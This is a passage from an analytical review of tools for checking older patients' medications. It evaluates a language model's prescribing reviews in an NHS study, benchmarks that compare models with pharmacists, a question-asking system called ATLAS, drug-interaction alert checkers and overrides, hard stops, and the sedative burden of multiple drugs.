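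| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Stating that Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, contains clopidogrel |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once |

Only the 25 factual errors, 14% of the total, are plainly failures of knowledge. The researchers class the other 153 as failures of context, in which the model's pharmacology was sound but didn't suit the patient or the situation. This ratio of about six to one depends on some debatable sorting. For example, in nine of the failures filed under uncertainty, the model had missed a hazard, such as a high anticholinergic burden. Counting all nine as failures of knowledge would lower the ratio to about four to one.

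An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier she had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model flagged all four as missing and proposed restarting them. That might have been right for a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician saw the withdrawal as appropriate end-of-life planning. A patient rarely comes off four heart medicines at once by accident, so a doctor would normally ask why before restarting any of them.

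The model's instructions already covered both mistakes. They listed preventive medicines in very frail patients as needing no action and noted that two prescriptions for the same drug are often deliberate. The model made the mistakes anyway, so adding another sentence to the instructions is not a reliable fix.

The amitriptyline case is closer to the invented patient's. A woman of 76 with cognitive impairment and constipation was taking 10 mg a night. The model correctly identified the drug's anticholinergic burden as a problem, but proposed stopping the drug immediately and starting a safer one such as sertraline. The clinician agreed that she should come off amitriptyline, but over several weeks. At such a low dose the mistake might have done little harm. Suddenly stopping the invented patient's oxycodone or bisoprolol would be more dangerous, because stopping an opioid that way can cause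 withdrawal and stopping a beta-blocker can make the heart race.

An experienced clinician also estimated the harm each faulty recommendation could cause if someone carried it out without checking it. The clinician rated 48.3% of failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as causing mild harm and 7.5% as causing moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death. These ratings are reassuring for a system that drafts proposals for a GP, but would be less so for one that issued orders, since about one failure in twelve could then lead to at least moderate harm.

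The potentially severe failure concerned a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. She took verapamil, which is normally unsuitable in heart failure, and the model proposed stopping it immediately. But she was probably taking it to control her heart rate, so she needed a safer replacement first. The researchers' instructions gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as their example of a correct answer, although for a different reason. Nobody can tell whether the example caused the failure, but it suggests that the people who write the instructions share responsibility for how drastic a model's recommendations are.

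### Harder patients and repeated runs

The model did worse with more complicated patients. Its score, which combines the problems and the plan on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three measures overlap heavily, and together they explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a rule that escalates every patient on ten or more medicines would miss many of the bad answers.

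Chance accounted for some of the rest. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient and used a second language-model system to score its answers against the clinician's verdicts. For a typical patient, the best and worst runs scored 0.55 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. Only 14% of patients got consistently similar scores. The automated scorer varied much less, so most of the difference came from the model's reviews.

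Repeating the review was most likely to change the result for patients the model had not flagged. It gave the same result on only 62.9% of later runs for these patients, compared with 96.4% for patients it had flagged. A GP who ran the review twice on a patient with no problems could easily see a problem flagged only the second time.

Normand and colleagues used these repeat rates to estimate anchoring, or how far the answer on the screen had swayed the clinician. Anchoring is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They multiplied the 206 patients with a problem by 96.4% and the 71 without by 62.9%, which gives about 243 expected agreements, or 87.8% of 277. In 95.7% of patients, the clinician had actually agreed with the model about whether there was a problem. The researchers treat the 7.9-percentage-point difference as the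 minimum effect of anchoring.

That estimate is probably too high, because a model's answers can match a clinician's more often than they match each other. If a model flags a patient in nine runs out of ten, two runs chosen at random will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a clinician who independently thinks the patient has a problem will agree with 90% of the runs. By the same reasoning, an independent clinician could have agreed with up to about 94% of the study's answers. The remaining gap of about two points could be due to chance.

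Anchoring may still have affected the results in ways this calculation can't measure. The clinician added missed problems for at least 28 of the flagged patients, so they did not simply accept the model's answers. But they found no problems in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged, and the sensitivity of 100% depends entirely on those 59 judgements. The obvious check was to have a second clinician review the patients without seeing the model's answers. Normand and colleagues explain that restricted access to the data made it hard to add reviewers.

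### How many flags would be right

Almost three-quarters of the patients in the study had a problem, which makes a flag look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. Suppose instead that a GP runs the system on 1,000 patients and that 10% of them have a problem. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

- 100 patients have a problem, and the model flags all 100.
- 900 patients have none, and the model wrongly flags 16.9% of them, or 152.
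- Of the 252 flags, 100 are right, which is about 40%.

The paper's own estimate for the general population is far better, at 90.2%. It comes from 95 patients with usable data, chosen partly by whether the model had flagged them. The clinician confirmed 46 of the 51 flags and found no problem in the 44 unflagged patients. The researchers then weighted these results by the model's 46.3% flag rate in the wider population. This gives a specificity of 92.3% and implies that 41.5% of adults have a prescribing problem that needs action.

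Most of the gap between 40% and 90% comes from the difference in the share of patients who had a problem. If that share were 41.5% and the specificity stayed at 83.1%, 81% of flags would be right. The higher specificity accounts for the rest of the gap.

It is hard to believe that two in five adults of all ages need a change in their medicines by a busy GP's standards. A practice with 10,000 adults would receive about 4,600 flags. A careful reviewer may well improve that many prescriptions, but the same clinician made these judgements with the model's answers on the screen, and a GP with a stricter threshold would find fewer flags worth acting on. Repeated runs could further lower the share of flags worth acting on. The researchers' anchoring calculation implies that a rerun would correctly raise no flag for only 63% of patients without a problem. At that rate, if 10% of patients had a problem,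 fewer than a quarter of flags would be right.

Care-home residents take more medicines and probably have more problems, so a flag for the invented patient deserves more trust than one for a healthy 40-year-old. The GP would still have to check the proposed change, since the model often suggested the wrong treatment for patients it had correctly flagged.

### Beating pharmacists on textbook cases

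Language models have done much better in examinations. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 pharmacists from three hospitals on 100 questions from textbooks used to train clinical pharmacists. The models dated from late 2024 to mid-2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books.

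On the 51 questions with a single right answer, each grade of pharmacist averaged between 83% and 90%, while Grok 4 scored 94%. On the ten questions with several right answers, the pharmacists got about two fully correct and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, got eight. The 39 short-answer questions were closest to real work because they asked for the type of error in a prescription and a way to correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on these, with 0.43 out of 1. The three most senior pharmacists averaged 0.32 and the most junior grade averaged 0.25, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 0.23.

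Everyone scored low, which suggests that the marking was harsh. An answer that put the error in the wrong category scored zero, and part of the remaining mark depended on how closely the wording resembled the textbook's. The researchers also trained a mid-ranking model, Qwen3-32B, on more than 2,400 further cases. Its short-answer score rose by nearly 30%, and it moved into first place. The model may have improved partly by getting better at pharmacy and partly by getting used to the format.

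The test shows that good models contain a great deal of knowledge about medicines, and that a pharmacist without a reference book is at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that a model would review the invented patient better than her pharmacist. A textbook case includes the facts needed for the answer, but her record may not mention that she is constipated, and a pharmacist can ring the care home to ask. It is also unproven that a pharmacist would do better, because nobody gave the NHS records to pharmacists working without the model, and they might not have beaten 46.9% either.

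### When a warning doesn't apply

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested more directly how models use context. They wrote 467 questions from published safety rules, including the Beers criteria and lists for pregnancy and childhood. Some of the questions came in pairs that differed in only one fact about the patient, which changed whether the rule applied.

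In one question, a 73-year-old man with back pain had a creatinine clearance (another measure of kidney function) of 52 mL a minute. The rule calls for a lower dose of tramadol only when clearance is below 30, so he didn't need one. The medical model Lingshu-32B cited the clearance of 52 and wrote that no drug on the list needed a lower dose, but then chose tramadol anyway because it can build up when the kidneys are weak.

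The 28 models averaged 57.7% on questions where the patient's details triggered a warning and 37.1% on questions where the details made a warning unnecessary. When they wrongly kept a warning, their explanations mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time, so they had usually identified the detail but hadn't changed their answer to reflect it.

Safety rules without a language model can also miss the patient's context. In the NHS study, the clinician reviewed 73 patients whom a valid prescribing indicator had flagged and agreed that 51 needed the change. For antipsychotics in dementia, the clinician agreed in only five of nine cases. Replacing a model with fixed rules would remove the variation between runs but would not supply the missing context.

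Hou and colleagues' results also help to show what a newer model might have achieved in Cheshire and Merseyside, because they included gpt-oss-120b. That model answered both questions correctly in 30.3% of pairs, compared with 29.2% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 and 48.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best result. A newer model can therefore be much better at this, but isn't always.

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on real hospital records, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first there. Each question gave a patient's history up to a particular moment and a list of medicines with doses and routes. The model had to pick the ones the doctors had ordered next and leave out five wrong options designed to look plausible for that patient. Gemini picked exactly the right set in 46.1% of 1,547 questions. Even leading models sometimes overlooked a fact stated in the record,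 and scores fell later in a hospital stay, when there was more to read. The test treats the doctors' orders as correct, though some may not have been.

These results already lag behind the technology. *Large Language Models in Post-Acute and Long-Term Care* (2026), a letter published in July, names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark as the leading models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in any of these tests. The NHS researchers could not run even the largest models available in 2025, because their secure computing system was too small, so their 46.9% is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The kinds of failure are likely to persist after that figure is out of date, because no model can take account of reasons that nobody recorded.

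### ATLAS: asking before advising

*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, a system called ATLAS that looks for missing facts and requests them before it settles on a plan.

ATLAS stores guidelines as a graph that links drugs to diseases, risks, monitoring and safer alternatives. For each patient, it keeps the links that apply, removes those that don't, and marks as unresolved any that depend on missing information. The result is the patient's *conflict graph*. If a patient's record has no code for kidney disease, for example, a simple rule treats the kidneys as healthy, whereas ATLAS treats their condition as unknown.

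ATLAS bases its questions on the unresolved links. It starts with the most serious possible risk and, among equal risks, chooses the question that could affect the most decisions. After each answer it rebuilds the graph and revises the affected parts of the plan. It stops when no remaining question could change the plan or when it reaches its limit. In one example, a 79-year-old wanted pain relief and was considering aspirin or a similar anti-inflammatory drug. The first two questions were about kidney function and stomach disease, and both answers counted against those drugs. A third question, about heart failure, added nothing, and ATLAS recommended paracetamol.

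A *safety gate* checks each plan for contradictions and unresolved conflicts before it is released, and sends any faulty part back for revision. If a drug is listed as both recommended and best avoided, the advice to avoid it takes precedence. When Wang and colleagues switched the gate off, the share of cases with an unsafe recommendation rose from zero to 26.9%.

ATLAS runs on a fixed table of rules and calls no outside language model. Its developers made the table by recording how a team of software agents handled 39 practice cases and condensing the recordings. ATLAS therefore closely resembles STRIPA, but it can also ask questions.

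Wang and colleagues compared ATLAS with leading language models on three sets of invented cases. The second set is GeriMedBench, their interactive test, which hides important facts and allows up to three questions. The table gives the share of cases in which every part of the answer was correct.

| Test | ATLAS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several diseases, all facts given (201 cases) | 92.0% | 38.3% | 34.8% | 32.3% |
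| Several diseases, facts hidden (76 cases) | 23.7% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| One disease, choice from a list (612 cases) | 94.1% | 92.6% | 81.2% | 76.5% |

The large lead in the first row mostly reflects differences in completeness. Automated marking found no unsafe recommendations there from ATLAS, Gemini or Claude, and found one in 0.5% of cases from GPT-5. The language models lost marks mainly by leaving out a caution or an alternative, or by adding one that the guidelines didn't support.

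Wang and colleagues built the cases and the correct answers from guidelines, including the Beers and STOPP/START lists. The three leading language models were also at a disadvantage because ATLAS had guidelines stored in its graph, while they had to answer without access to them. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the benefit of having the guidelines from the benefit of the graph and the questions. It would be useful to repeat the test with Gemini given access to the guidelines.

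A small human review gave ATLAS a more modest advantage. Three clinicians compared its answers with Gemini's in 40 cases without knowing which was which. By majority, they preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in five, with seven ties. They judged one ATLAS answer and two Gemini answers potentially unsafe. The automated marking had found no unsafe ATLAS answers in either of the sets these cases came from, so clinicians may have safety concerns even when the automated marking finds no unsafe answers.

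In the hidden-fact cases, which are the most relevant to a care home, ATLAS was completely right less than a quarter of the time. It scored 74% for uncovering hidden safety facts but 44% for changing its plan correctly in response. These cases also used Korean and Japanese guidelines, so the need to ask questions may not explain the whole drop from 92%.

Cases made from guidelines are also limited to the problems and answers that the guidelines describe. The right plan for the frail woman of 80 depended on what she and her doctors were trying to achieve. For the invented patient, ATLAS might generate questions about falls or breathing problems, because the answers affect whether lorazepam is safe. It would generate a question about her last bowel movement only if someone had added a link between constipation and agitation to the graph.

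## Checking for drug interactions

A proposal to prescribe lorazepam usually has to pass an interaction checker before it becomes an order, whether it comes from rules or a language model. A *drug interaction* occurs when one drug changes the level or effect of another. Checkers are far simpler than language models and very good at finding interacting pairs in their database. But they warn about so many harmless pairs that clinicians dismiss most of the warnings, including some that matter.

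### From a drug name to a warning

When someone adds a drug, a checker goes through four steps:

1. **Identify the ingredients.** It converts brand names and products into standard ingredient codes.
2. **Look up every pair.** It searches for each pair of ingredients in a knowledge base, which pharmacists compile from trials, case reports and pharmacology.
3. **Assign a severity.** The knowledge base grades each interacting pair.
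4. **Respond.** Depending on the grade, it shows a note, interrupts the prescriber with a message, or blocks the order until a clinician acts.

The first step is difficult because the same drug can appear under many names. A checker that doesn't recognise a brand of ibuprofen can't warn about its interactions. *SafeRx* cites work in which matching names to RxNorm, an American standard for drug names, revealed links between drugs and side effects that inconsistent naming had made harder to detect.

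Knowledge bases grade severity differently. Lexicomp uses letters from A (no known interaction) through C (monitor) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination), while Micromedex uses minor, moderate, major and contraindicated. A "major" interaction in Micromedex may be life-threatening or need treatment to prevent serious harm, according to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*. A message that interrupts the prescriber typically explains the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug, as *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes.

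The number of pairs grows faster than the number of drugs:

pairs = number of drugs × (number of drugs − 1) ÷ 2

The invented patient's nine medicines make 36 pairs. Lorazepam forms a pair with each of the nine, which brings the total to 45.

### Drug levels and drug effects

*Drug–Drug Interactions in Elderly Patients with Potentially Inappropriate Medications* divides interactions into two kinds, according to what changes. In a *pharmacokinetic* interaction, one drug changes how much of another is in the body. For example, diltiazem, which slows the heart, also slows the removal of apixaban. Among older Americans with atrial fibrillation who took apixaban or the similar drug rivaroxaban, the risk of serious bleeding was about a fifth higher with diltiazem than with metoprolol, a beta-blocker like bisoprolol.

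In a *pharmacodynamic* interaction, drug levels usually stay the same, but the drugs' effects add up or oppose each other. For example, the invented patient's sertraline and furosemide together can lower sodium more than either does alone, so her GP has another reason to order a blood test before treating her agitation.

European experts drew up a list of 66 potentially significant drug interactions for people aged 65 and over, most of them pharmacodynamic. Zerah, Henrard and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of drug-drug interactions in older people before and after hospital admission*, applied the list to 1,950 hospital patients with a median age of 79. On admission, 54% had at least one listed interaction. Five pharmacodynamic entries accounted for 78% of all the interactions found. These five mostly involved drugs that affect potassium, act on the brain or slow clotting.

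### Three pairs from one medicine list

The system should block an order that would combine oxycodone with lorazepam. Both drugs cause drowsiness and can slow breathing, and the Beers criteria recommend against combining opioids with benzodiazepines. The invented patient hasn't started lorazepam, so a block takes no treatment away from her, and her GP has better options to try first, such as stopping oxybutynin. The GP should still be able to override the block after recording a reason, because the combination can be right for someone who is dying and distressed.

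Taking sertraline with apixaban can increase the risk of bleeding, so she needs monitoring. Sertraline reduces the supply of serotonin that platelets use to help form clots, while apixaban acts on a different part of clotting. But she probably needs apixaban, and stopping sertraline suddenly could cause withdrawal symptoms. The GP can keep both for now, check her blood count and ask staff to look out for black stools and unusual bruising. The combination is also a reason to keep omeprazole, although drugs of its class reduce bleeding only from the upper gut.

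It is right to accept the combination of ramipril and furosemide, which is standard treatment for heart failure. Ramipril raises potassium and furosemide lowers it, so these effects partly cancel out. The patient needs regular kidney and potassium tests whether or not the software displays a message. A message could be useful when a doctor starts either drug or raises its dose, because the patient's blood pressure may fall, but not at every renewal.

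The experts' list would handle the first two pairs poorly. Očovská, Maříková and Vlček (2023) point out in *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* that the list omits both opioids with benzodiazepines and drugs like sertraline with anticoagulants. Lorazepam would still trigger a warning, because the list has a separate entry for three or more drugs that act on the brain, and lorazepam would be the third after oxycodone and sertraline.

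### What a table of pairs leaves out

That entry is unusual because most checkers consider only two drugs at a time. Ten medicines make 120 possible groups of three, and nobody has studied most of them. Sedative effects can add up across a whole list, as the next section explains. So can effects on blood pressure, since ramipril, bisoprolol and furosemide all lower it. Očovská and colleagues linked combinations of several such drugs to hospital admissions, although the experts' list doesn't include those combinations.

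A more basic gap is that the checker misses drugs bought without a prescription unless someone records them. Suppose the invented patient has a sore knee and their daughter buys them ibuprofen. The list warns against combining ibuprofen with apixaban, ramipril or sertraline. Ibuprofen can also worsen heart failure and, taken with ramipril and furosemide, can damage the kidneys. Even if someone records the ibuprofen, the checker may show three separate messages about it, and the GP has to work out that stopping it would resolve all three.

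A table of pairs also ignores the dose, the patient's kidney function and the diagnosis. A rule described earlier proposed adding spironolactone to the invented patient's ramipril. The danger of that combination depends on her kidney function, the dose and her latest potassium result, but a simple lookup returns the same grade for her as for a 50-year-old with healthy kidneys. In Očovská and colleagues' study, combining spironolactone with an ACE inhibitor (the class that includes ramipril) contributed to two of the three admissions for high potassium.

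Timing causes many false alarms. Some pharmacokinetic interactions matter only when a clinician starts a drug, stops it or changes its dose. Others disappear once the first drug has worn off. *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues, 2024) describes how the checker at a Belgian hospital in Leuven treated drugs ordered within 14 days of each other as a pair. A doctor who correctly switched a patient from anticoagulant injections to tablets therefore got a warning about bleeding. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pairs of this type made up 49.8% of the hospital's 38,409 "very severe" alerts from 2019 to 2021. The hospital has since set different time windows for different interactions.

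Očovská and colleagues measured how often risky drug combinations had harmed patients. They examined the records of 812 patients aged 65 and over who entered a Czech hospital through its emergency department. Of these, 375 had a combination on the experts' list, and 35 of those (about one in eleven) had an injury or abnormal blood result that matched it. When the researchers used three general databases instead of the list, they found at least one interaction in 85% of patients. They also found ten cases of harm from interactions that the list omitted, so a shorter list reduces false alarms but misses more harmful interactions. They probably undercounted harm from drugs like ibuprofen, since they couldn't ask patients what they had bought over the counter.

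### Knowledge bases that disagree

Whether doctors see a drug interaction warning can depend on which database their hospital uses. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, published in May 2026, compared how three databases graded the same 107 interactions.

| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded "major" | 60.7% | 15.9% | 22.4% |
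| Advice to avoid or substitute a drug | 23.4% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Advice only to monitor | 37.4% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

The databases disagree more about which interactions are major than about which drugs to avoid. A system that interrupts for every "major" interaction would interrupt almost four times as often with Micromedex as with Lexicomp, mostly for drug pairs that a clinician would handle by monitoring or adjusting the dose.

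British doctors would also get different warnings from different databases. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* found that Micromedex put fewer than half of the interactions that the British National Formulary classes as severe into its top two grades. Some databases omit interactions that others list. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* checked patients' drugs in three databases, which produced 1,684 interactions between them, and only 318 appeared in all three.

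Even alerts graded as severe can be wrong. Two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of them high-severity, for *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. In 28 cases, the software warned about high potassium when a patient on a drug such as ramipril also received a product containing very little potassium, such as the laxative Movicol. This mistake could easily affect the invented patient, who needs a laxative because she takes oxycodone. A mistaken high-severity alert could put her GP off prescribing one.

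### Why clinicians override most alerts

Clinicians *override* an alert when they continue with an order despite it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see many useless warnings stop reading the useful ones.

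A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, they followed the advice in about 60% of the overrides. The override record alone isn't enough to confirm this, because picking "will monitor" from a menu is also the quickest way to close an alert.

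Some doctors do follow up on alerts. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, a hospital study from May 2026, looked at alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week of the alert, 91.9% of the geriatric patients had a heart tracing or a change of treatment. Nearly all of these responses were tracings, some of which staff might have done anyway. Only three of the study's 154 patients had a medicine changed, and all three had an abnormal tracing.

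Reviewers have judged anywhere from 3.2% to more than 90% of alert overrides inappropriate, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues, so an average would mean little. In Leuven, pharmacists who reviewed overrides of "very severe" alerts made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. The most relevant figures for a GP's patient come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered 36 American primary care practices. Prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. If those 496 were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about one alert in five (60% × 31.8%). That is too many to ignore, but preventing all overrides would be a bad remedy because about twice as many were appropriate as inappropriate.

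### Cutting and sorting the alerts

Hospitals have tried three main remedies: using the patient's own results, keeping only a short list of rules, and separating the most dangerous interactions from the rest.

*Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* describes how a Brussels hospital changed its alerts for combinations of drugs that raise potassium. The old system displayed a warning against every such combination. The new system displayed a warning, a recommendation to monitor the patient, or nothing, depending on the patient's recent potassium result. Doctors saw 92.8% fewer alerts, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.7% to 86.5%.

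Acceptance rose partly because its definition changed. Before, a doctor accepted an alert only by not prescribing the pair. Afterwards, monitoring potassium counted as accepting a middle-grade alert. The approach makes good sense, but the study was too small to show that it was safe. The researchers concluded that the change preserved safety, because dangerous potassium levels were not significantly more common. However, the odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 6.92, so the odds of dangerous levels could have fallen sharply or risen almost sevenfold.

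Pharmacists at a Chinese hospital limited their alert rules to 150 widely used and error-prone drugs. Doctors overrode only 15.0% of 18,666 alerts over about 18 months, according to *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*. That rate is impressively low, but there was no comparison group, and the rate doesn't measure the harm that the missing rules would have prevented.

*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* summarises the best-known evidence on grading alerts by severity, a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that clinicians couldn't override those alerts, so the result may be due more to blocking than to grading.

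A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provided stronger evidence. The units switched, in random order, to showing alerts only for high-risk interactions. After the switch, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. The trial's main measure was combinations given, not injuries to patients.

There is little evidence that interaction checkers prevent injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies from 1990 to 2024, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired prescribing (odds ratio 2.08) but didn't significantly reduce harmful interactions (0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reported more positive results. Prescribing improved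 in 58 of 69 studies, and patients benefited in seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes. But that review included every type of prescribing alert and counted favourable studies, so Holbrook and colleagues' pooled estimate is the better guide to interaction checkers. It suggests that checkers change prescriptions a little, but doesn't establish whether they make patients safer.

### Language models as interaction checkers

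A language model could in principle assess a patient's whole drug list at once, along with doses and test results. Most tests so far have measured a simpler task, finding interactions that are listed in a database.

For *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 750 scenarios, took the interaction grades from Lexicomp's drug reference and had three pharmacists check each scenario. In the hardest set, the models had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B found it in 69% to 80% of cases, and they missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that nobody should combine. Six drugs make only 15 pairs, but the invented patient's drugs make 36, several of which interact. Blotske and colleagues note that ordinary software finds every interaction in its own database.

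Scores were lower still when the interaction was part of a simulated consultation. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), the best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 38.12% of 1,380 interaction cases correctly, and GPT-4 answered 30.36% correctly. All of these models are now old or small.

GPT-5, by contrast, reported too many interactions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave it the medicine lists of 101 intensive care patients in September 2025 and compared its answers with the UpToDate interaction checker. They told it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. It reported 726, an average of 7.2 per patient against UpToDate's 1.1. Only 80 of these were in UpToDate's top two grades, and UpToDate listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed at least 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D, so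 it found at most 76% of the interactions in those two grades.

The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% measures only how often GPT-5 and UpToDate agreed that a patient belonged in grade D and not grade X. The patient counts also conflict. The median patient had no UpToDate interactions, so at least half had none, yet the analysis counts 84 of 101 patients as having a serious one. The counts of individual alerts are more useful. Some of the 349 extra warnings may be correct, given how much databases disagree, but no clinician checked them. A GP who received seven supposedly serious warnings per patient would soon stop reading them.

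Training can help models find prescribing hazards. The benchmark *MedGuardBench* (November 2026) tests models on interactions from DDInter, a public database, and on the 2023 Beers criteria. Small Qwen models largely failed without special training, while models trained for the task found most hazards but remained weak on interactions between drugs and food. Larger models released since GPT-5 may also do much better.

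A language model seems the wrong tool for looking up interactions, which a database does instantly and consistently. It would be more useful for steps that a database does badly, such as finding ibuprofen in a care worker's note or recognising that a patient has already stopped one of the drugs. Letting the model delete alerts is riskier, because if it wrongly removes a warning, the GP's screen won't show that there was one.

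### Which interactions should stop an order

A *hard stop* is an alert that blocks an order until a clinician acts. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly absolute hard stop against prescribing warfarin, an older anticoagulant, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the hard stop or to the existing pharmacist intervention. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the other group, according to Penn Medicine. After six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. That is about one delay for every 50 hard stops. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the hard stops prevented, so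 it doesn't show whether they did more harm than good.

Brian Strom, who led the trial, told HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* gave most weight to the characteristics of the patient and the drug together. A hard stop is easiest to justify when the order is likely to cause this patient serious harm and waiting a day for a clinician would do little damage. That suggests a short list of hard stops for new orders in someone like the invented patient.

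| New drug | Already taking | When to stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Lorazepam or another benzodiazepine | An opioid | Unless a clinician has recorded a reason, such as end-of-life care |
| Ibuprofen or a similar painkiller | An anticoagulant | Always |
| Aspirin | An anticoagulant | If there is no recorded reason, such as a recent heart stent |
| A second anticoagulant | An anticoagulant | If the two would overlap without a planned switch |
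| Spironolactone | Ramipril or a similar drug | If potassium is high or there is no recent result |

Aspirin and drugs like ibuprofen belong on the list of interactions to check. Očovská and colleagues linked 27 admissions to listed interactions. Of these, 19 were for bleeding, and nearly all of those involved one or the other.

One argument against a much longer list is that it would cause more delays. A hard stop at six on a Friday evening may hold up a care-home resident's medicine until Monday, which is acceptable for lorazepam but could be dangerous for an antibiotic. Frequent stops would also lead prescribers to type any reason that lets them proceed. And if software blocks useful combinations because of a theoretical risk, patients lose treatment that works. Očovská and colleagues warn that both missing and harmful treatment hurt older people more than younger ones.

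Blocking renewals requires even more caution. If the software blocked the invented patient's next supply of apixaban because she also takes sertraline, it could prevent a bleed but leave her without protection against a stroke. It would be safer for the software to continue the supply and refer the combination to her GP for review.

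## Checking for sedation

Most interaction checkers compare two drugs at a time. Several drugs that each make a patient slightly sleepy can pass every paired check and together leave her unable to stand safely. Her *sedative burden* is the combined sedating effect of all her medicines, and her *anticholinergic burden* is the combined effect of those that block acetylcholine, such as oxybutynin. Software can estimate both before a new drug is added, but someone has to check the patient in person to find out whether the estimates were right.

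### How mild effects add up

Three of the invented patient's nine medicines already act on her brain: oxycodone, oxybutynin and sertraline. A GP could justify prescribing any one of them. Adding lorazepam would strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main calming chemical, and relax her muscles. Together, the four drugs could leave her sleepy, confused and weak in the legs.

Slowed breathing is rarer than a fall but can kill within hours. When someone breathes too little, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and the brainstem normally responds by making them breathe more. Opioids such as oxycodone weaken that response. A benzodiazepine tablet taken alone seldom stops anyone breathing, but it deepens sleep and relaxes the throat muscles. If an opioid has already weakened the drive to breathe, the patient may not wake when their airway narrows. Since 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration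 (FDA) has required both types of drug to carry its most prominent warning about combining them.

The danger is greatest in the first days of treatment and after any dose increase. The invented patient calls for extra caution because oxycodone reaches higher levels when the kidneys work poorly, and because a chest infection, one possible cause of her agitation, would reduce her lungs' reserve capacity.

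### The Drug Burden Index

Hilmer and colleagues (2007), in *A drug burden index to define the functional burden of medications*, proposed the best-known way of adding up these effects. The Drug Burden Index is a sum over every sedative or anticholinergic drug that the patient takes:

Drug Burden Index = sum of D ÷ (D + d)

D is the patient's daily dose of a drug, and d is the minimum recommended daily dose. Each drug contributes a value between 0 and 1.

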